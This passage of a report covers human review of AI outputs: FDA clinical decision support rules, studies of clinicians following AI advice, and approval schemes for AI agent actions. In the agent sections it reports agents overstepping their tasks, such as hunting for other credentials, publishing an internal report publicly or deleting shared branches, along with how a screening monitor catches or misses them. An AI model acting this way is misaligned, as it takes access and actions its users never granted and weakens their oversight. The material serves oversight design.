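2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

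The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, so a tool that analyzes a scan is a device whether it gives one diagnosis or a ranked list of ten. The kind of output matters only under the third criterion, and the reviewer's ability to check that output matters only under the fourth. "Independently review" means only that the clinician can look at the software's reasons, which is a weaker meaning than the phrase has in a fingerprint laboratory.

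### One option or several

In 2022, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) accepted lists of options, ranked or not, but rejected any "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA's slides for a webinar that October, gives the example of a tool that lists approved asthma treatments for a doctor to choose from. That tool could qualify for the exemption, but a tool that picked one treatment could not. Risk scores also failed the criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in the legal commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

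The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Under the revised version, a single specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. A company can therefore sell such software without the agency's review. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA remains free to enforce the rules later, because it hasn't changed its reading of the law.

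The guidance illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products. Slides for a March webinar, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), add the criterion that each regulated version fails:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | 4 |
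| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image itself | 1 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | 4 |

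The two versions in each row make much the same kind of claim but differ in the input or the time available for review. A doctor with a long-term cardiovascular risk score can check the smoking history, consider whether the formula suits this patient and discuss it at the next appointment. If the score covers the next 24 hours, the doctor may have to decide immediately whether to admit the patient. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information.

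Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance gives no cut-off between "future" and "the next 24 hours", so a 30-day risk score could fall on either side. A hospital can set its own cut-off by timing how long its clinicians take to check the advice. If they need ten minutes and have to act within five, they can't review it properly, whatever its legal status.

### The argument over single answers

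The FDA justified the 2022 rule by arguing that a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information. With a list, the doctor can at least see that there is a choice. A single recommendation with an "accept" button is also close to the trivial monitoring described under "Sorting an output", because the doctor can block the advice but not improve it.

The law firm Covington argues that the old rule was hard to follow because it seemed to require a list even when only one option was appropriate. This gave companies a reason to pad their lists with poor options. Suppose a tool's first choice of antibiotic is right for 950 patients in 1,000, and the company adds two poor alternatives to avoid regulation. If doctors pick one of these for 2% of the 950, 19 patients get a worse drug. To offset this, the longer list would have to prevent 19 of the 50 errors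 in the tool's first choice, or 38%.

A company could also satisfy the old rule with a ranked list, even if doctors almost always took the top option. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* raises a legal objection too, arguing that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the Act.

The new policy avoids padding but leaves open who decides that only one option is appropriate. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't specify how developers should judge this. One example comes close to a criterion by allowing a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But an improbable diagnosis can still be too dangerous to leave out. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with a certain kind of chest pain, 980 have a strained muscle and 20 have a blood clot in the lung. A tool that reports only the strain would be right 98% of the time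 but could contribute to several deaths.

The back pain example is also hard to reconcile with the policy. The tool recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, and many patients could reasonably try either. So when a tool gives only one answer, the reviewer should ask what the next-best option was and why the tool didn't recommend it.

A list isn't necessarily easier to check, either. The FDA describes a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It gives several options, clearly identifies its inputs and leaves the doctor plenty of time, but it fails the fourth criterion. The doctor can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient, and so can't tell whether the ranking makes sense.

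The fourth criterion matters more under the new policy because the clinician may be the first person outside the company to examine the advice. Gonzalez and Newberger think some of the old limits were too cautious, but they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses could endanger patients if companies haven't properly validated them.

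### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, also considers how serious the illness is. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device, and sorts it by the purpose of its output and the condition it deals with.

The framework distinguishes three purposes. Software *informs* if it gives options or collects information without triggering immediate or near-term action. It *drives* care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping with a diagnosis or spotting early signs of disease. It *treats or diagnoses* if people or connected devices will act on its output immediately or in the near term.

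A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures, or timely treatment matters for limiting lasting damage, but the need isn't normally so urgent. Non-serious conditions change slowly and predictably, and need only minor treatment. Category IV has the highest impact:

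| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV includes software that tells two types of stroke apart so that doctors can choose a treatment. Category III includes an app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper, and category I includes software that stores blood pressure readings for later review.

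The grid fits part of the rule in "How much review a claim is worth", because it combines what the output does with the harm an error could cause. It also partly covers whether people can catch errors, since the definition of a serious condition assumes that the user has enough time to notice bad advice. But it leaves out how often the software is wrong. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) says that regulators and companies have no agreed way to estimate the probability of software failure, and that it can help to assume a probability of 1. That is a cautious assumption for designing a product, but a hospital deciding which recommendations to review first still needs real error rates. Without them, it will treat a tool that is wrong once in 20 cases like one that is wrong once in 2,000.

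The line between informing and driving is also hard to draw. The IMDRF puts software that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease in category II. It cites the rule for *informing* care in a *critical* condition, but describes spotting early signs of a condition that isn't normally urgent, which sounds more like *driving* care in a *serious* one. Both rules lead to category II, so the classification is the same either way. People who commented on the FDA's 2019 draft also wanted the two terms explained more clearly. The FDA didn't use the grid to interpret the four criteria in its final 2022 guidance.

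Regulators can disagree about urgency as well. Both the IMDRF and the FDA discuss a tool that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and planned exercise. The IMDRF considers the patient's condition not normally time-critical. The FDA says the tool supports time-critical decisions, and regulates it partly for that reason.

The 2025 document supplements the grid with factors such as the type of output, when it arrives, how much the software does without a person, and how well it explains its results. It also suggests asking whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output. Its output types are less helpful for planning reviews because they group diagnoses with recommended treatments, and a treatment can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

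### Do instructions sway people more than descriptions?

The FDA's old rule and the IMDRF grid are both based on the assumption that an output's form affects how strongly it influences people. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested one version of this assumption with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

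The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary indicated he was Muslim. One group got no AI advice. The others got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or biased towards suggesting a call to the police for African-American and Muslim men. For some people, the advice was worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag when the model predicted a risk of violence.

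Without AI, neither race nor religion had a significant effect on decisions. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if 40% of clinicians would call the police for a white man, about 51% would do so for an African-American man. Non-experts showed similar effects. Biased flags had no significant effect on either gap.

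Adam and colleagues also measured how much the model's advice to call the police, or its flag, changed the odds that people would do so. A ratio of 1 means no effect:

| Participants | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The flags reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. Clinicians followed the unbiased model less when it used flags, and non-experts showed no significant response to flags from either model. The study measured bias, not whether people made the right choice for each caller, so it can't show that flags lead to better decisions overall. The two formats also differed in how often people saw advice, since instructions appeared on every call and flags only on some.

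Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) got a seemingly opposite result in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They gave 35 trauma providers, mostly doctors, 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each child, participants had to decide whether to give blood and whether brain surgery was necessary. They heard a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

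Three cases came with no AI support. Three had a display that collected the important facts as the report went on, and six had the same display plus risk predictions and recommendations at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations vs no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
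| Information alone vs no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendations vs information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The third interval runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds of being right, so the study was too small to show whether recommendations add anything to the information.

The timing of the recommendations makes their effect on accuracy even harder to judge. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the rest, 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, and two changed from right to wrong after an incorrect one. These changes account for only about three of the roughly nine percentage points in accuracy between this condition and no support. Some people gave their first answer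 after seeing the recommendation, which could explain more of the gap, but chance and differences between the cases may also have contributed.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies are consistent if recommendations influence people more than descriptions do, because that influence helps or hurts depending on how good the advice is. In the trauma study, people without support were right about 56% of the time and the recommendations were right 75% of the time. Someone who simply adopted such advice in half of all cases would be right about 66% of the time. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, the same habit would reduce their accuracy to 48%. Adam and colleagues' biased model gave advice skewed against particular groups, so following it more closely made decisions less fair.

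The studies also differ in what they count as a description. A flag for violence is a judgement about the caller, and a doctor can act on it without looking at anything else. The trauma display mostly gathered facts such as vital signs, which doctors still had to interpret. The crisis-line advice came with the summary, before people had decided, whereas many trauma providers had already chosen an answer when the recommendation arrived.

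A hospital should therefore find out how accurate a tool is, and for which patients, before choosing how to present its advice. If the tool has clearly outperformed the hospital's clinicians on similar patients, a recommendation may be the better choice. If nobody has tested it on some groups, it is safer to show clinicians the facts and let them draw the conclusion. The fact-checking experiment described under "What the kind of claim changes" suggests the same.

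Neither study compared a single option with a list, which was the distinction in the FDA's 2022 rule. That rule would probably have rejected both the instruction and the flag, because it also counted a warning that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as a specific output. The image-labelling experiment under "Lists built to contain the answer" did compare one suggestion with ten, and people did about as well with either. They weren't doctors choosing treatments, but the result gives no reason to think that adding options makes people review advice much better.

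### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician can also write down a plan before looking at the recommendation, much as FBI examiners record their analysis of a latent print before they see a known one. According to earlier research reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, people can be less likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, if they have to make a provisional decision first or if the advice is delayed. Users also found systems that work this way less useful.

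Whether a doctor should decide before seeing the software's advice depends partly on which of them is more accurate. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments and is right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the software would be right in 27 and only the doctor in 7. If the doctor sees the advice first and follows it in 80% of disagreements, 86 patients get the right treatment. If the doctor decides first and then follows the advice in only 50% of disagreements, 80 patients do. Deciding first protects about two patients from bad advice but causes about eight to miss out on good advice, so it would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did at least about four times as much harm as ignoring good advice. If the software were right less than 70% of the time, deciding first would help even if both errors were equally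 harmful.

Time pressure complicates checking a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues describe three studies whose participants were not experts in the task. Rastogi and colleagues showed people AI predictions at the start, and people with more time were better at moving away from wrong ones. Cao and colleagues gave the advice after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more willing to change their minds. In both studies, people in a hurry seemed to stick with whatever came first. Swaroop and colleagues found that under time pressure, showing the advice first led to faster answers with similar accuracy.

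Because the recommendations in the trauma study came late, many participants had a chance to decide first. One emergency doctor said that disagreeing with a recommendation was useful even if the recommendation was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such disagreements uncomfortable, and 12 participants ignored the recommendations altogether.

Deciding first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought without the software. If a doctor at first disagreed with the software in 50 cases and then followed it in all 50, the hospital should check whether the doctor is really reviewing the advice. Without a record of the doctor's first plan, those cases would look like ordinary agreement.

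### Signing off a recommendation

The FDA's fourth criterion doesn't cover what the clinician should do, but the FDA's list of what the software should show the clinician is a good starting point for a sign-off procedure. The list includes the intended patients, the inputs, the method and data behind the advice, the test results, and anything missing or unexpected in the patient's own data. The procedure below adds the alternatives and the patient's wishes, because advice based on correct facts can still be wrong if there is a better alternative or the patient doesn't want what it recommends.

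If there is time, and the tool isn't clearly more accurate than the clinician, the clinician starts by writing a one-line plan without looking at the advice. They then go through five points:

| Look at | Record | Be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient belongs to a group the software was built for and tested on | Any mismatch, such as age or pregnancy | Why the advice applies to this patient |
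| The main inputs, compared with the medical record and what the patient says | Anything missing, wrong or out of date | Which inputs led to the advice |
| The guideline or studies behind the advice | The source and its date or version | How the source supports this step |
| The next-best option, doing nothing, and any warnings about the treatment | The best alternative and the reason for rejecting it | What new finding would change the decision |
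| What the patient wants from treatment | The patient's stated preference | Why this step suits the patient as well as the disease |

Finally, the clinician records whether they accepted, changed or rejected the advice, and why. The system can automatically add the exact recommendation, software version and time.

For example, suppose a tool recommends a type of penicillin for a chest infection. The patient is an adult in the guideline's intended group, the guideline is current, and penicillin is the usual first choice. When the doctor checks the inputs, the patient mentions that penicillin once caused swelling of the face, a reaction missing from the record. The doctor chooses a different drug and corrects the record. Checking the guideline more carefully would not have found this error, because the error was an omission in the patient's record.

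The last column is a test a colleague can apply in a minute. A clinician who can only answer "the software recommended it" hasn't reviewed the advice. Some software makes a better answer impossible. The FDA gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose which information it used or which factors mattered most. A hospital can still use such a tool if tests show it works, but it shouldn't count a clinician's signature as a check on the tool's reasoning.

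Few hospitals would have enough staff time to apply the full procedure to every recommendation. If a hospital's software makes 300 recommendations a day and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 hours. If 250 of them are reminders for routine tests, which a nurse can confirm in 15 seconds each, and only the other 50 get the full procedure, the total falls to less than four and a half hours. A second clinician could use some of the time saved to do blind reviews of recommendations for treatment that is hard to reverse, such as major surgery.

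Urgent advice needs most of its checking done in advance. A nurse who gets a sepsis alarm can't stop to read the studies behind it, and a signature would show little more than that someone saw the alarm. The hospital should test the alarm on past patients beforehand and agree on a first response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as an immediate bedside examination. Staff can complete the record once the patient is safe, and a clinician can later review a sample of alarms, along with cases of sepsis that the software missed.

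## Approving an action by an AI agent

A bad recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it, but an AI agent that acts by itself can cause harm directly. It may also never state a claim that a person could check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which limits the data a system may use, from action control, which applies at the moment the system acts.

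If an agent tidying a company's files issues a command to delete a folder, the reviewer has to work out what the command will do, whether the user wanted that, and whether anyone could undo it. The command is neither true nor false, so the reviewer can't check it the way an officer checks a face search match against a photo.

AI agents also take far more actions than a person can examine. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from June 2026. These sessions contained 761 million calls to AI models, or about 58 per session, and nearly every call came with an action such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic found that each user message to its coding agent, Claude Code, led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

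At ten seconds per action, approving every action in a 58-action session would take almost ten minutes. Letting them all run without approval would be risky, because the chance of damage grows with each action. If one action in 1,000 did damage, about one such session in 18 would include a damaging action.

### How a permission request works

An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read a file, run a command or click on a web page. In Claude Code, a proposed call goes through roughly these steps, according to Anthropic's documentation:

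1. The model proposes a call, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).
2. Claude Code, the software around the model, compares the call with rules that the user or company has set. A "deny" rule blocks it, and an "ask" rule normally sends it to a person.
3. The software applies the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, most edits, commands and network requests need approval. Other modes let some or all of them through.
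4. The software looks for an "allow" rule, which approves this type of call in advance.
5. If the call still needs approval, the user sees it and can approve it once, approve similar calls from then on, or refuse.
6. The result or the refusal goes back to the model, which makes its next call or tries another way.

The rules hold because the software enforces them. Anthropic notes that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly recommends blocking a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it. It also recommends refusing by default when no supervisor is available. Unattended Claude Code sessions in Manual mode do this, unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

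Requests from a browsing agent are harder to judge than requests to run a shell command. A shell command specifies an operation, but a click could open a menu or buy a flight. IMDA points out that an agent with a browser can do anything a person can do with one. A useful request would therefore describe the effect of the click, such as "pay this airline $420".

Some developers add an explanation of the command. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, describes complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, it explains that the command will copy and compress the database without changing the original. This helps users who can't read the command, but the explanation is another AI output that could be wrong.

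In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people caught fewer of the AI's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdict, which is a reason for caution about showing reviewers an agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second AI model that screens the agent's actions. The developers hide the agent's explanations from this model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. For human reviewers, ordinary software could supply the key facts, such as the number of files, the recipient or the amount.

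### Five tests for sorting actions

Approval usually depends first on whether the action only reads or also writes. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but has to ask before it edits them. Reading can't damage a database, but it can expose secrets. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began read-only searches of settings files for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different task.

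The next test is whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts scheduling a meeting, which is easy to change, with emailing someone outside the organization. But reversing a step doesn't always reverse its effects. Dayos, an automation company whose system IMDA describes, treats password resets as fully reversible and lets an agent do them without an engineer. If the agent gave an impostor a new password, a second reset would lock the impostor out, but they would still have any files they had copied.

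It also matters whether an action's effects stay inside the organization. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer could recognize the danger only by checking the destination.

Size is easier to test when the request includes a number. For example, a company might require approval for payments above a set amount. For data and computers, the software may have to count what a command would affect, because a command that stops many programs can look much like one that stops a single program. Another Anthropic agent tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 groups of running software.

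The hardest part is judging whether the user asked for the action. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Both actions served the user's goal, but neither user had specified the job or branches the agent chose. Anthropic's screening model treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

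These tests could remove most prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% of them as irreversible. At 58 actions per session, that would be about one irreversible action every two sessions. This estimate is rough because it combines different products and the model could see only part of what each agent was doing. A company would also want prompts for some reversible actions, such as reading medical records.

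### How published schemes compare

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others that the user wants to approve. It also describes four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every action to an agent working without approval, though people may audit it later.

Those levels draw on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision and not an inevitable result of greater capability. A developer can build a highly capable agent that still has to ask for approval. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore's version leaves out the consultant level, at which the agent leads the work but asks the user for expertise and preferences.

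Dayos sets the level of review for each type of IT request rather than for each action. It scores each type on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits some of them. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent isn't allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Considering whether a person could realistically review each step is unusual, and it is useful because approval gives little protection if the reviewer can't catch the error.

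The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, has included optional labels for tools since March 2025. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with outside systems. A tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive. The protocol calls the labels hints because the tool's supplier writes them, and an agent shouldn't rely on them unless it trusts the supplier. The labels also describe the tool, not the particular call, so a payment tool has the same labels whether it sends $5 or $50,000.

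| Scheme | What it sorts | Least oversight | Most oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Agents and their significant steps | People may audit afterwards | A person approves every action |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | The user's role | Observer | Operator |
| Dayos | Types of IT request | Agent acts, with regular audits | Agent may not act |
| CodeBuddy | Individual actions | Reads without asking | Asks again about suspicious commands |
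| Claude Code's auto mode | Individual actions | Reads and edits project files without screening | Software blocks the action |
| MCP labels | Tools | Read-only | Destructive |

A company could combine these schemes by choosing the approver role for an agent, using MCP labels to spot read-only tools, and setting its own rules for each payment. But few schemes come with evidence that their reviewers catch errors. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for AI language models and found that authors often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule. Most of the mechanisms in those studies were supported by arguments but not by measurements.

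### How often people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's earlier account and 97% in the one from August 2026. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because if 97 out of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

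Developers call this decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many routine requests. Some of it could have another cause, because sessions with more than 50 requests may have involved people who clicked quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. The company was also arguing for its own alternative, an automatic screening system called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

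Human approval would have added little to the software screening. The software blocked 937 commands and people refused 143, but the software had missed only six of those 143. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught just 5% of the 116 commands that the software missed, so those commands were also harder for people to spot.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, when Manual mode was still the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

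Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That may be a sensible way to supervise coding, where most mistakes are easy to fix. But the interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions people catch. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Interrupting an agent also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

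IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves a complicated database command in one second probably hasn't read it. Slow responses are harder to interpret, since the reviewer could have been reading carefully or doing something else.

### Ways to reduce approval fatigue

#### Fewer requests

The five tests can limit approval requests to actions that deserve attention. If designers don't do this, users tend to find their own ways to avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Many had also written rules that let any Python program run, and such a program can do almost anything a shell command can.

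A safer rule covers one narrow job, such as running a tool that formats code. How long an approval lasts matters too. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission for a shell command can last for the whole project. The reverse might make more sense, since a shell command can do more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking again if a command that matches an earlier approval looks suspicious.

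#### Approving a whole plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the files and writes a plan before it changes any code. The user can edit, reject or approve the plan, and after approving it can choose whether to approve each code change as well. Editing gives the user more control than a yes/no button, and one plan can replace dozens of approval requests. The plan is in effect a recommendation, so a reviewer can check its facts, reasoning and alternatives as with any other recommendation.

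The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than single requests, although they may be rejecting designs they dislike rather than dangerous ones. A plan can also leave out important details. For example, a person who approves "Remove unused files" doesn't know which files the agent will treat as unused. Agents also depart from their plans when something unexpected happens, as with the report that wouldn't upload. Approval should therefore cover only the steps and targets named in the plan, and anything else should require a new request.

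#### Automatic screening

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without screening, and the second AI model checks most other actions. The second model makes a quick decision first, then looks more carefully only at actions it would otherwise block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

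The model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The test also left out cases that nobody noticed, because it drew on sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

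Results from real use also favour screening. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

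#### Undo periods

An undo period gives people time to reverse an action. An agent could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or move files to a bin that empties after 30 days. This is close to level 6 on the older automation scale, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes it in time. The delay helps only if someone checks the queue before the time runs out, so a person needs to be responsible for doing that.

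Reviewing afterwards lets the reviewer see the combined result. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the developer then reads all the changes together. The developer might notice that two edits conflict, which would be hard to spot from two separate requests. But this mode lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking. Version control, which stores earlier copies of a project, can only restore files that someone has saved to it.

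### A small test with insurance appeals

US health insurers often require approval before a treatment, and patients can appeal if the insurer refuses. For *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) built a system that decides these appeals and chooses how much review each decision gets. The system can overturn the refusal in full or in part, uphold it, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective.

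Some decisions take effect immediately, and people later review 10% of them. Others wait until a person has reviewed them. The system chooses between the two based on the record of its own reasoning, including whether its conclusion survived an attempt to argue against it. The system can raise the level of review above the default but can't lower it.

Seck tested the system on 11 cases and reports that five went to the sampling queue and that 10 of the 11 decisions were right. The case-by-case results show only four in the sampling queue, with the fifth on hold, and two wrong decisions. Both wrong decisions were among the seven that had to wait for a person, and all four in the sampling queue were right.

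A good scheme should produce that pattern, but luck could easily produce it too. If the system had chosen seven of the 11 cases at random, both errors would have been among them 38% of the time. Four correct decisions are also weak evidence about the error rate in the sampling queue. Even if half of such decisions were wrong, four in a row would be right about 6% of the time. With 10% sampling, there is about a two in three chance that nobody would review any of the four.

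Seck also compared the system with two simpler ones, which made more errors. Those systems had no review levels, so all their errors counted as unflagged. The test didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show whether they would have corrected the two wrong decisions.

One of the four decisions in the sampling queue upheld a refusal. If a decision like that is wrong, a patient goes without treatment, and nine times out of ten nobody would review the decision. Seck is more concerned about approving a treatment that doesn't meet the criteria. An insurer using such a system would have to decide how bad each error is before choosing which decisions can skip prior review. So far, the study shows that a system can sort its decisions this way, but not that the sorting is reliable.

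### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 invoices a month. The agent reads them, drafts payments, pays known suppliers and adds new ones. Most invoices are for less than $5,000 and come from known suppliers. Each month, 40 invoices are for larger amounts, 20 suppliers are new, and 10 known suppliers change their bank details.

| Step | What could go wrong | Review depth |
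|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and draft a payment | Wrong amount or supplier, but no money moves | None, though software compares the draft with the order |
| Pay a known supplier under $5,000 | A small loss that may be hard to recover | Spot check of 5% |
| Release the day's payments | An unusual total or an unfamiliar name | Quick confirmation |
| Pay a known supplier $5,000 or more | A large loss | Independent review before payment |
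| Add a supplier or change bank details | Every later payment goes to the wrong account | Blind independent review before any payment |

For the independent review, a second person works from the invoice, order and delivery record, not the agent's draft. For the blind review, they take the supplier's phone number from a signed contract or another trusted source, call for the account number, and write it down before they see what the agent entered. They shouldn't use the phone number on the invoice, since a fraudster could have put it there.

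The company needs about 17 hours of review a month if a spot check takes two minutes, a daily confirmation three, an independent review ten and a blind review 15. Approving four steps for each invoice, at 20 seconds a step, would take about 22 hours. Under the rule in "How much review a claim is worth", the company uses deeper reviews where an error would cost most, and the reviewer avoids about 4,000 clicks.

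The table works only if the company gets the steps right. If it had treated bank details as ordinary contact information, the agent could have updated them without review. An email that seemed to come from the company's usual printer could then have arrived with new bank details and an invoice for $4,800.

The agent reads the email, which changes nothing. It updates the printer's record, which anyone can reverse, and drafts a payment, which moves no money. Then it pays a known supplier less than $5,000. Each step is harmless or routine by the company's rules, but together they send $4,800 to a thief. The person who confirms the day's payments sees a familiar name and a normal amount. The spot check has a one in 20 chance of selecting the payment. If the thief did this every month for a year, there would be a 54% chance that the spot checks missed all 12 payments.

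Splitting the steps between two agents wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent making payments would rely on the record the other had changed. The software has to check how the steps connect. Anthropic's screening model treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if an agent writes a program and then runs it, the model assesses what the program does. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted information moves through a system. Here, it would show that the account number came from an email and reached a payment without anyone verifying it.

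Limits on single payments have a similar weakness. Three $4,800 invoices would each pass a $5,000 limit, but the supplier would receive $14,400. The company also needs a limit on the total for each supplier and each day. Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, does something like this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the whole transfer, and the hardware blocks anything the director hasn't authorised.

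## When a lead is treated as a finding

The invoice fraud worked because someone made a payment based on a record nobody had reviewed. Claims can go wrong in the same way. For example, an officer gives a face match only a quick look because it is a lead, and then a colleague uses it to arrest someone. Each may have followed the review scheme at their own step, but nobody gave the match the review that an arrest requires.

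### A cheque fraud arrest in Kentucky

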